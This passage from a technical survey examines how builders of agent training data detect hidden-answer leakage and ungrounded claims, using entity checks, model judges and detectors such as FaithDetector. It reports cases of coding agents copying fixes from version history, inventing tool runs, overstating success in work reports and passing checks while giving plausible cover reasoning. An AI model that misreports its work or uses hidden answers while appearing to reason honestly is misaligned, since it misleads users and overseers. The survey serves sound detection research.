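| DAG | 95.84% | 94.28% | 4.16% to 5.72% |
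| Solver | 98.00% | 92.01% | 2.00% to 7.99% |
| Program | 98.45% | 97.00% | 1.55% to 3.00% |

Without guidance, the teacher had no hidden answer to leak, so those failures must be invented facts, other unsupported steps or mistakes by the checker. The increase in failures with guidance therefore indicates leakage better than the failure rate itself. Failures increased most for solver tasks, where they quadrupled. This makes sense because only the teachers for those tasks received hints about the solution. Some of the increase may be because guidance lets the teacher complete harder tasks, which may produce more unsupported reasoning even without leakage.

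The rates also depend on the accuracy of the checker. Let *u* be the true share of ungrounded trajectories, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of grounded trajectories that it wrongly rejects. The check then rejects this share of the whole:

s·u + f·(1 − u)

A check that misses most leaks would therefore still produce a high pass rate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested models on the similar task of finding signs in a transcript that an agent had access to the solution. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the cases that humans had labeled, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42%. If AgentOmnia's check never rejected a good trajectory, about 3.7% of the accepted solver trajectories would still be ungrounded at a 70% detection rate, and 12% at a 42% rate. AgentOmnia's check may well be better than either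 model, but we can't tell from the pass rates alone.

An agent may use a hidden answer without leaving a trace in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the correct solution, the transcripts rarely showed it clearly. Many agents did the task in good faith, and some failed it with a solution of their own, so the answer was available to them but did not leak. An agent can also follow a hint while giving a plausible reason for every step, and a check that looks for unsupported statements would accept that run.

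The answer can also be in the repository. In one example from Mohl and colleagues, an agent working on a Django bug found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the explanatory comment. A groundedness critic would accept this because a tool result shows the whole patch, but the student would learn to look up fixes instead of working them out.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) audits models that give feedback to a student. A judge found leaks in at most 5% of their responses, with the lowest rates when the feedback model had no access to the answer. These rates are close to AgentOmnia's range, but the judge looked only for feedback that gave the solution away, and the rates depend on the judge's accuracy too.

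### HEAL's statistical sign of a shortcut

HEAL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, gives the teacher model the answer when it repeatedly fails a mathematics problem. For the hardest problems, HEAL keeps the start of a failed attempt, up to the point where the teacher's uncertainty suddenly rose, and the teacher continues from there with the answer provided. A filter called PURE then checks for steps that jump to the answer, without using a model to judge the reasoning.

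PURE uses two quantities that the teacher model can compute. Perplexity measures how surprising a step is, given the problem and the steps before it. The lowest possible value is 1, for a step the model was certain to write. Negative log-likelihood measures how uncertain the model is about the correct answer once it has read the step, and it is near 0 when the model is almost sure. For step sₜ of a solution to problem *q* with answer *a*, the score is:

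Rₜ = perplexity(sₜ | q, earlier steps) / (NLL(a | q, steps up to sₜ) + 0.01)

A high score means that the step was hard to predict but left the model confident of the answer. Suppose a solution suddenly states that the result is 36. If that step has a perplexity of 8 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.1, it scores about 73. An ordinary line of algebra with a perplexity of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 2 scores about 0.75. PURE ignores the last two steps of each solution, where stating the answer is normal, and takes the highest score among the remaining steps. It then discards the 20% of solutions where this score is highest.

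The formula uses the model's confidence after the step, not how much the step changed it. Once a solution has properly derived the answer, the uncertainty is close to 0, and even a completely predictable step can score almost 100. A solution that includes checks after deriving the answer may therefore look suspicious.

An audit by GPT-5.4 suggests that the PURE filter is useful but imprecise. The audit found that 8 of 30 repaired solutions were invalid or dependent on the given answer before filtering, compared with 3 of 30 afterwards. Of 30 solutions that PURE had rejected, 17 had such problems, so the filter had discarded 13 acceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues describe PURE as a heuristic, not a verifier of individual steps.

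The filter also improved the student. With Qwen2.5-14B, the average score over five benchmarks was 58.9% with PURE and 54.2% without it. Ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts reached 51.1%, so the answer-aware solutions seem to have helped even without the filter. Lee and colleagues got a conflicting result. They used the answer only on problems the model had failed, and adding those solutions lowered its MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. The results probably differ because their model was learning from its own solutions and had almost mastered the test, while HEAL's student was weaker than its teacher and had more room to improve.

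PURE would be hard to apply to coding agents. A mathematics problem usually has one short answer, whose probability is easy to compute, but many patches can fix the same bug. In a good investigation, opening the right file can also make the cause obvious at once, so a filter would have to separate information in the tool's output from the agent's own assertions. Even then, PURE would measure whether a step was predictable, not whether it was supported. A common guess about how a function works may have low perplexity and pass even if the agent has never opened the function.

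## Checking names and numbers by rule

A guess about code usually has to include a name, such as that of a function or a file, and a simple program can check whether that name has appeared before. P2T's critic starts with this kind of entity check. It extracts the names and numbers from a step and searches the earlier part of the run for each one. The check uses no language model, so it takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text.

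*From Patches to Trajectories* states the condition as:

Ents(y) ⊆ Obs(h)

Ents(y) is the set of entities in step *y*, and Obs(h) is the set of entities that have appeared in the visible prefix *h*. The procedure is:

1. Search the step's reasoning and tool-call arguments with a fixed set of text patterns. The matches form Ents(y).
2. Remove common words and identifiers shorter than three characters.
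3. Search the prefix with the same patterns to get Obs(h).
4. Strip the workspace directory from file paths in both sets, so that `/workspace/moto/core.py` and `moto/core.py` count as the same file.
5. Look up each of the step's entities in Obs(h), and reject the step if any is missing.

In P2T, the check rejects 13.4% of the steps that the curator rewrites.

### What counts as an entity

| Pattern family | Example |
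|---|---|
| Relative and absolute file paths | `moto/ec2/responses/security_groups.py` |
| Dotted module and class names | `moto.ec2.responses` |
| Names in function and class definitions | `def save` |
| Other identifiers | `describe_security_groups` |
| Line references | line 197 |
| Error types | `KeyError` |
| Command-line flags | `-n` |
| Numbers with at least three digits | 6041 |

These patterns suit Python projects. The accepted file extensions cover Python, C, JavaScript, TypeScript and some text and configuration formats, so a critic for Java or Go would need a longer list. The check skips numbers below 100 because they are so common.

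Identifiers are harder to extract because many are also English words. In the moto run, the check treated "filters" as an entity. P2T's stop-list removes Python keywords and only the 200 most common English words. The curator's step also contained the words "deeper" and "sibling", but the paper does not list them among the step's entities, so the program presumably has another way to separate code from prose.

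Dotted names get a looser match. The name `a.b.c` passes if either `a.b.c` or `b.c` has appeared, because code often refers to the same thing with a longer or shorter prefix. This can let an error through. If the agent has seen `session.close` in the code for a server, it can write `Client.session.close` and pass the check without having seen a client with a session.

A file viewer usually prints only the number 197 in the margin, while the agent writes "line 197". A program that looks for the agent's exact text in the viewer's output would not find a match, so it should compare only the numbers.

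### Two steps checked by hand

Suppose the agent has read the moto issue and viewed lines 190 to 200 of `/workspace/moto/ec2/responses/security_groups.py`. It might continue with this step:

> `describe_security_group_rules` reads its filter with `_get_param`. I'll view more of `moto/ec2/responses/security_groups.py`.

Or it might write this instead:

> `describe_security_group_rules` should call `_filters_from_querystring`. I'll open `moto/ec2/responses/_base_response.py`.

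| Entity | Where it appeared earlier | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| `describe_security_group_rules` | Issue and file view | Both steps |
| `_get_param` | File view | "View more" step |
| `moto/ec2/responses/security_groups.py` | File view, after removing `/workspace/` | "View more" step |
| `_filters_from_querystring` | Nowhere | "Should call" step |
| `moto/ec2/responses/_base_response.py` | Nowhere | "Should call" step |

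The "view more" step passes. The "should call" step fails because it names a helper that nothing the agent has read mentions, even though calling that helper does fix the bug. A curator steering the run towards the fix could easily name the helper too early, and the check catches this kind of leak best.

If the target fact involves a name the agent has not seen, P2T instructs the curator to choose a smaller action that brings the name up first. In the actual run, the search of the neighbouring function did this.

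### Whether the agent's own messages count

Unlike the main text, P2T's appendix also includes names from the agent's own messages in Obs(h), and the worked example accepts names from the issue text as well. Counting the agent's messages can allow a name the agent invented to pass the check.

Suppose the teacher says early on that moto probably has a function called `parse_ec2_filters`, but no such function exists. That remark puts the name into Obs(h) under the appendix's rule, so the curator can use it in any later step. Under the main text's rule, the name stays unknown until a tool returns it.

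The main text's rule has a problem too, because some legitimate names come only from the agent. The curator's search command in the moto run used the flag `-n`. The paper reports that this flag had already appeared in the issue or the file views, but a search flag is unlikely to appear in Python source code and probably came from one of the agent's earlier commands. The rule would admit such a flag if it also counted names from the agent's successful tool calls, but not from its reasoning.

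Tool outputs can contain names the agent invented. If the agent tries to open a file that does not exist, the error message normally repeats the path, and the path then counts as observed. A critic should therefore not count a name as observed if it appears only in messages saying that something is missing.

### Errors the check misses

The check tests whether names have appeared, not whether the sentence about them is right. Each of these statements would pass late in the moto run, once the agent has seen all the names:

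- "`describe_security_groups` reads its filters with `_get_param`." Both functions exist, but the relation is false, because `describe_security_groups` uses the other helper.
- "`test_create_and_describe_security_grp_rule` passes." The agent might write this just after a test run in which it failed. The verdict is wrong, but "passes" is not an entity.
- "`_get_param` matches keys exactly, which is why the filter fails." The cause is unsupported if the agent has not yet read `_get_param`.

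A claim that names nothing passes automatically. For example, "The bug must be in the database layer" passes because Ents(y) is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

The check can also accept outdated names, because Obs(h) only grows. If the agent renames a file, the old path remains in the set, so the check still accepts a later step that refers to it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a stricter check for plans that an agent writes before acting. Every value in a planned step must come from the prompt, the initial state or an earlier step, and the check rejects values that have gone stale. A critic for coding agents could similarly remove a path from Obs(h) when a command deletes or renames the file.

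### Correct steps the check blocks

A step that creates a file must name it before the name appears in any tool output. If the curator proposes writing `scripts/reproduce_bug.py`, the path is not in Obs(h), and neither are the names of any new functions in the script. Counting the agent's earlier messages does not help, because the new file first appears in the step under review. Nearly every P2T task includes a reproduction script, so the rule as written would often stop the curator from adding one. The teacher can still write it, since P2T does not check the teacher's steps. An exception for new files could require only that the agent has already seen the parent directory.

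Conventional paths cause a similar problem. A developer who has seen `moto/ec2` might reasonably try `tests/test_ec2`, because many Python projects arrange their tests this way. The developer isn't claiming that the path exists, and the tool will report an error if it doesn't, but a strict entity check still rejects the step. This does little harm if the agent can list the `tests` directory first, and the student then learns a slightly more careful habit.

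The check can also reject numbers that follow from earlier ones. After viewing lines 190 to 210, an agent may try to view lines 180 to 220. P2T's model judge explicitly allows an agent to widen a range by a few lines, but a step must pass both checks, and the rule check can still reject this one because 180 and 220 are three-digit numbers that may not have appeared before.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. The agents answered questions using simulated tools such as weather services and calendars. The rule withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but only about 24% of these were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. This was partly because the rule also counted list numbering and fragments of dates as numbers. The 24% figure is rough because it relies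 on a crude marking method, which Gurram found agreed with human labels no better than chance.

A more careful validator in the same study converts times and units to a common form and accepts simple calculations such as averages. It marked 46.8% of answers correct, compared with 44.1% without the time conversion and 45.0% without the calculations. Literal matching would therefore have rejected a small but noticeable share of good answers.

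### Checking against the repository

A rule can instead look names up in the repository. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines a coding agent's command just before it runs. The tool works out what the command assumes, for example that a path exists or that a module exports a certain name, and checks those assumptions against the files and installed packages. If it cannot tell whether an assumption holds, it lets the command through.

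On 2,508 expert-labelled actions, 94.0% of the tool's warnings were correct. Its F1 score of 0.817, which combines precision and recall, implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid actions. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with almost 18 seconds for a language model judge that was also less accurate.

StateMirror checks whether names exist, which is a different property from groundedness. It would accept the "should call" step's path and helper because both exist, even though the agent had not seen them, and it would reject an invented module however often the agent had mentioned it. A dataset builder usually has the repository and can run both checks, using the record to catch leaks and the repository to catch false names.

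Shan and colleagues also show that test-pass filtering leaves many such errors in the data. In 32.3% of the successful runs they studied, the agent made at least one tool call that assumed something false about its environment. Across successful and failed runs, more than 85% of these calls involved files or Python names. That share partly reflects the study's definition, which covers only invalid tool calls, not mistaken reasoning. Most of these errors produce a visible error message, so the student at least sees the correction.

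### Rules for tool arguments

Tool arguments are easier to check than prose because each value has its own labelled field. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk and a checker that keeps a pool of known values, starting with those in the customer's request. In each of 50 runs, Mohammadi altered one call so that the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code. The checker caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. The conditions were favourable because the correct runs followed a fixed six-step script and the codes were easy to compare.

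The same checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent's final reply contained an invented promise, because it does not check the reply. It also missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, since every value in that call was genuine.

Extra rules can catch some cases where the agent misuses a genuine value. In another 50 runs, the agent took the order total from an earlier lookup and refunded that amount, which the system had not authorised. The checker caught all 50 because it also has rules about amounts. A designer can write such rules for a refund desk because it has only a few relations between values to list in advance, but a repository has far too many.

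*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GEM, a pipeline that turns web text into dialogues between users and tool-using assistants and requires tool arguments to be grounded. Its rules check only that each tool exists and that the argument names and types are correct. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the user supplied each value or it can reasonably be derived from the dialogue. A model can accept a date that the assistant worked out from "next Friday", whereas a text match would reject it.

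The available validation measures the trained students' performance, not the judge's accuracy. Without the model check, an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark fell from 30.25% to 27.38%, while a 32-billion-parameter student's fell only from 44.88% to 44.25%. The check also covers misread context and false statements about what the assistant can do, so these drops can't be attributed to the argument rule alone.

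One of GEM's published dialogues shows how an assistant can pass grounded arguments to its tools and still get the facts wrong. A tool reports that a picture frame of 56 by 76 cm is too large for non-glare glass. The assistant gives the maximum as 60 by 70 cm but says the height of 76 cm is within limits. It then recommends a frame of 54 by 74 cm, which is also too tall. The numbers in its tool calls all came from the dialogue, but it compared them incorrectly.

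### Rules for invented tool use

An agent can also report a result from a tool it never ran. Gurram's rule flags a run if the record contains no tool output but the answer presents a result or action as coming from a tool. The rule excludes refusals, statements of intent and empty or placeholder answers. Across 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it flagged between 0% and 42.5% of runs.

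Gurram compared the rule with a GPT-4.1-mini judge on 734 runs that contained no tool call. The judge also flagged 96.4% of the cases the rule flagged, but the rule caught only 66.3% of the cases the judge flagged. The true rates are therefore probably higher, though the study has no human labels to check either method against.

Much of the problem came from the program that ran the agents. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling format. A dataset builder can prevent many such fabrications by stopping the model after each tool call and waiting for the result.

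The simulated tools do not seem to have been the cause. In a pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference was within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance. GPT-4.1's rate dropped more, by 8.8 points, and the confidence interval for that drop extended beyond the margin. The pilot used different tasks from the main study, so it supports the comparison between real and simulated tools more than the main study's exact rates.

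The rule needs to be narrower for coding agents, because they nearly always run at least one command and so have some tool output. A more useful version would link each kind of claim to a kind of command. For example, if the agent writes that it ran the tests, the record should contain an earlier test command.

Searching by wording alone is an unreliable way to find claims that a program has run. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, searched model responses for statements that a program had run and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators judged whether each one presented a run as completed, and two experts reviewed those that passed and confirmed 10. The other 16 included plans to run code, hand calculations and descriptions of what a program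 would return.

All 10 came from smaller models, eight from two versions of ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. Ran and colleagues treat the count as a lower bound because the search matched only certain wordings and did not cover the models' reasoning traces. The audit therefore shows that models do invent program runs, but not how often. It also shows why a phrase search needs a further step to distinguish "I ran the code" from "I would run the code".

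## Judging by model whether the evidence supports a claim

An entity check can show that an agent has seen every name in a sentence, but not that the sentence follows from what the agent has seen. To check whether it follows, critics use an entailment judge, a language model that assesses whether the earlier part of a run supports a proposed step.

### What the judge sees and returns

After the entity check, P2T runs its judge only on the steps that the curator has rewritten. The judge receives the issue text, the complete visible prefix and the proposed step, including its tool call. It does not receive the correct patch, the tests or the target fact towards which the curator was steering. If the judge's input included the target, it might rate a step as sensible because the step leads there, even if the prefix does not support it.

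The judge labels each step valid or invalid. When it rejects a step, it also names the criterion the step broke and quotes the offending words. It does not have to justify an acceptance, so someone auditing the data later cannot see which tool output the judge relied on.

In the moto run, the judge accepted the curator's step about the neighbouring function. According to *From Patches to Trajectories*, an earlier view of lines 190 to 210 had shown the end of `describe_security_groups` just above the faulty function. The agent could therefore already tell that the two functions were in the same file and did similar work.

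The judge runs on the same model as the teacher and the curator, so it may accept the same unsupported ideas. The paper acknowledges that the correctness of its judges in individual cases is "empirical rather than formal".

### P2T's four criteria

A step must meet all four of these criteria:

- **Reasoning.** Every assertion is in the issue or the prefix, or is one immediate inference away. The prompt specifically forbids naming a root cause before its symptom has appeared.
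- **Arguments.** Every file path, line number, symbol and flag in the tool call has appeared before, or is an obvious variation on something that has.
- **No mention of hidden answers.** The text contains no terms such as "golden patch" or "reference solution", and no hint that somebody is guiding the agent.
- **Continuity.** The step follows naturally from the run so far, without a sudden jump in knowledge or an unexplained change of focus.

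The reasoning criterion catches unsupported claims that an entity check cannot. The sentence about `_get_param` matching keys exactly fails the criterion's general rule because the agent had seen the symptom but not the code that would explain it.

The criterion for arguments largely repeats the entity check, with more room for judgment. Taken literally, it would also wrongly fault a step that creates a file, because the new file's name has not appeared anywhere. A model will probably excuse this, although the prompt does not include that exception.

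A text search could find most mentions of hidden answers, but a model is still useful because a project may have legitimate reasons to mention an Oracle database. With either method, the criterion catches only careless wording.

Continuity goes beyond groundedness because it is the only one of the four criteria that covers the curator's choice of action as well as its words. An agent that suddenly opens an unrelated file may make no unsupported statement, but the jump suggests that it used information from outside the transcript to decide where to look. Continuity is also the vaguest criterion, because honest investigators change direction when they reach a dead end, and the judge has to decide whether the agent has explained the change well enough.

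### Why the judge may not open the repository

A judge that could open the file defining `_get_param` would find that the function does match keys exactly, and it might accept the sentence even though the agent had never seen that code. Claims that leak from a correct patch are usually true, so a judge that checked them against the code would tend to confirm the ones it was supposed to catch.

Other judges, including AgentOmnia's evidence check, work under the same restriction. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a judge prompt that checks an assistant's claims against the tool outputs it received, regardless of whether the claims are true. If a tool returned an error and the assistant reports it, the claim counts as grounded.

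In *DeReAct* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reads complete runs without seeing the reference answer and decides whether the final answer follows from information in the run. It separately judges whether the agent admitted that it was guessing. This is useful because an honest guess and a confident invention both lack evidence, but a student model would learn different habits from them.

A judge that cannot open the repository cannot read the parts of a file that a tool output left out, or check whether the output was misleading.

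### A verifier for individual facts

P2T's progress score depends on which facts from its graph a run has established. A separate model call, the verifier, decides this given the issue, the prefix and one entry from the graph. The verifier too may not open the repository, because the score should reflect what the run has uncovered rather than what an agent could find out.

The verifier requires that some action in the run match the entry's unlocker and that the output of that action entail the entry's statement. It judges the match by intent. For example, the curator's prompt describes an unlocker that reads lines 183 to 197 of the moto file to see how the neighbouring function handles filters. The agent instead ran a text search that returned line 186, which contains the call to the helper, and P2T counted the fact as established.

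Requiring both conditions ties each fact to a particular tool output. An agent cannot establish a fact about the code just by stating it, or by opening the right file if the output stops before the relevant line.

When the verifier accepts a fact, it gives the number of the matching step and a short quotation from the output. A program could catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the output. The claim judge would be easier to audit if it also had to give a step number and a quotation.

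The verifier's task is easier than the judge's because it receives a single statement and does not have to find the claims in a paragraph of reasoning. But it runs far more often, because after every step it checks each fact not yet established. With 15 facts to establish, a ten-step candidate could need up to 150 verdicts.

### Agreement between a judge and an entity rule

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared a model judge with an entity rule. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, and collected 1,917 answers. The rule accepted an answer if every name, path and number in it had appeared in a tool output. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the full tool record and the answer, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim. The researchers ran the judge five times per answer and combined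 the verdicts.

The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient, but their figures contradict this. The two acceptance rates add up to 27.3%, and the methods disagreed on 22.4% of answers. The remaining 4.9% counts the answers that both accepted twice, so both accepted only about 2.5%:

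| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Rule rejects | 3.9% | 75.2% |

Most of the answers that the judge accepted had therefore failed the rule. In some of these, the agent may have correctly joined a directory name and a file name it had seen separately. But the rule accepts every refusal that names nothing, and refusals made up most of the extra passes when the researchers told the larger models to answer only from evidence. The study has no human labels for groundedness, so it does not show which method was right more often, but it does show that the judge does not simply apply the same test more strictly.

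### Checking each turn against what came before

*GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads a whole run, whereas P2T's judge reads one step at a time. GrepSeek's agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia with shell commands, and one model generates the training data in two roles, Tutor and Planner. The Tutor has the answer and works backwards from it to find commands that retrieve the evidence. The Planner, which does not have the answer, then drafts the reasoning for each step in forward order, and the Tutor edits the draft so that it leads to the prepared command.

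The hidden answer influences every command, whereas P2T's curator rewrites at most one step in ten. Checking only a few steps would miss most places where the answer could leak.

For each turn, the judge works out an "information frontier", which consists of the question, the outputs of earlier turns and common knowledge. A run fails if any turn breaks one of four rules:

1. The reasoning may not name a fact outside the frontier.
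2. The command may not use a search term outside the frontier.
3. The action must match the reasoning. An agent that writes that it has the answer may not then run another search.
4. An earlier output must state the final answer or clearly imply it.

In one example, the agent must find the city where a hotel company linked to the Oberoi family has its head office. It fails if it begins by saying that it will look up the Oberoi Group, because the question mentions only the family. The same sentence is fine once a search result has named the company. In another example, the agent must find the length of a track and searches for "6.213" before that number has appeared in any output, so it could not have known to search for it.

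An entity rule could catch both leaks, but it would also block good searches. An agent looking for a head office may reasonably search for "headquartered", even if that word has not appeared yet. GrepSeek's judge allows synonyms and careful guesses about how an article might be worded.

The frontier is stricter than P2T's standard in that it excludes the agent's own earlier reasoning. GrepSeek's prompt also limits what counts as common knowledge. An agent may assume that Delhi is in India, but not that the Oberoi Group is based there.

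Salemi and colleagues also instruct the judge to reject a run when in doubt, because they prefer a clean dataset to a large one. The prompt makes one exception for turns marked as deliberate mistakes, which may contain confident reasoning that leads to a wrong command, so that the student can learn to recover. The student may also learn some of the misplaced confidence.

### Judges that see only the outcome

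A judge that read only the user's request and the agent's final reply would use less compute. Mohammadi measured what such a judge misses, using the simulated customer-support desk described earlier. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one added fault each. Qwen2.5-14B judged each run twice, once from the request and final reply alone, and once from every step with instructions to check each one.

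Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. The reply-only judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, since the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

| Added fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: Δ |
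|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Used an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped too early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

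The step judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but with a sample that small, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of its alarms would be wrong if only 5% of runs were faulty.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as its access to the steps. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its Δ on the four faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69. Δ rose to 1.00 when the prompt told the judge to check each step.

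The last row of the table is the most relevant to groundedness, because an invented promise is an assertion without evidence. The step judge caught only 9 of 50, although its instructions said the reply should assert only what the observations support. Eight of those nine were the same sentence about a voucher. In one of the runs it missed, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool output had mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, concluded the agent had followed the procedure, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92.

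Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict did not help. On 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three samples had flagged the run. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its 99% recall is misleading without its results on correct runs.

These are small models from 2024, and the added faults were clear-cut. In a separate set of 60 runs where a model controlled the agent, rules found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had added. Newer models would probably do better, but the invented promises suggest that a critic should check each assertion separately, because a judge checking actions may overlook what the agent says.

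### Errors in real work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes FaithDetector, a judge that checks individual claims. The study uses SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A claim counts as unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not support it. This is close to the definition of an ungrounded claim, but the study covers reports that deployed agents gave to users, so applying its results to synthetic trajectories is an inference.

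To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers started with cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes:

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 | 3.2% |
| | Wrong account of what the agent did | 13 | 3.8% |
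| | Wrong result of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |
| | Wrong object, such as another feature | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Wrong version or state | 12 | 3.5% |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Work less complete than claimed | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Promised behaviour missing under some condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| | Intermediate result treated as proof that something works | 56 | 16.5% |
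| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 | 7.4% |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | 5.0% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims have more than one label. Two researchers coded the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Many of the errors appear in reports of work the agent really did. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory contained 10. Another pushed a fix and said it was already in a pull request, but that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In a third case, an assessment suggested that an audio component might not be passing on any sound. The final report stated this as the established cause, although no test had isolated the component.

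A tool's output can appear to support a claim when it doesn't. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a linter that checks code for errors and formatting problems, but kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary even when it has found problems. An entity check would not catch this mistake. A judge has to notice from the command that the agent filtered the output, and recognise that the remaining line shows only that the check ran.

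The distribution will probably differ in synthetic trajectories. Final reports mostly describe what the agent achieved, while steps in the middle of a run more often describe what the code does and why. The sample also favours errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Unsupported causes, the main concern in the moto example, may therefore be more common in training data than the 7.4% here.

### How often reports were wrong

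To measure how common unfaithful claims were, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. Claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true figure for these reports may be higher. The sample comes from public repositories whose developers had chosen to log their sessions, and the study does not present the figure as an estimate for coding agents in general.

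When users challenged a claim, dealing with the error took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity.

### Testing FaithDetector

FaithDetector runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a complete report and the run that led up to it, but not the user's later objections. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason. The list of error types guides what it looks for.

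The researchers compared it with the same model given only the prompt "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" This baseline could read and search the same run. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, and the main measure was macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of errors found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, which gives the two classes equal weight even though faithful claims are more common.

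| | FaithDetector | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published rates, which imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. If a filter removed every claim that FaithDetector flagged, about 3% of the remaining claims would be unfaithful, compared with about 10% for a filter that used the bare prompt.

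The 95% confidence interval for the gain in macro-F1 runs from 9.71 to 15.49 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study did not separately test two possible causes of the gain. FaithDetector has the list of error types, and it also has to return a verdict on each claim it finds, whereas the baseline may stop after finding a few problems. According to the study, the human annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the scores too high.

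In one example, an agent said it had built a web page list with infinite scroll, meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the baseline, a bare prompt, reported no clear problem in the agent's summary.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that the command `npm install`, which installs a JavaScript project's dependencies, had generated the file `package-lock.json`. According to the record, the file was not in the directory before the command ran there, and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, and the baseline accepted it too. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

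FaithDetector's judgment is defensible under the strict definition of groundedness, since a developer can configure npm not to write the file. But a critic that required a separate check after every routine command would reject a lot of sensible work, or teach students to list the directory each time they install something. A judge's prompt therefore needs to state which ordinary effects of a successful command the judge may assume.

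## Combining the two checks and handling failures

P2T accepts a rewritten step only if it passes both the entity check and the entailment judge. If y′ is the rewritten step and *h* is everything before it, the gate for a candidate continuation *s* is:

Ground(s) = 1[Ents(y′) ⊆ Obs(h)] · Claim(y′, h)

The first factor is 1 if every name and number in the step has appeared before, and 0 otherwise. Claim(y′, h) is the judge's verdict, which is also 1 or 0. P2T multiplies the result by the candidate's total progress score:

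Eff(s) = Ground(s) · Σ Progₜ

If the step fails either check, the whole candidate scores zero, however much progress it makes. This strictness makes sense because a leak usually helps progress. For example, a curator that reveals the cause of a bug will often send the teacher straight to the fix. If a failed check subtracted only 0.2 points, a leaking candidate with a progress score of 0.70 would still beat a leak-free one with 0.45.

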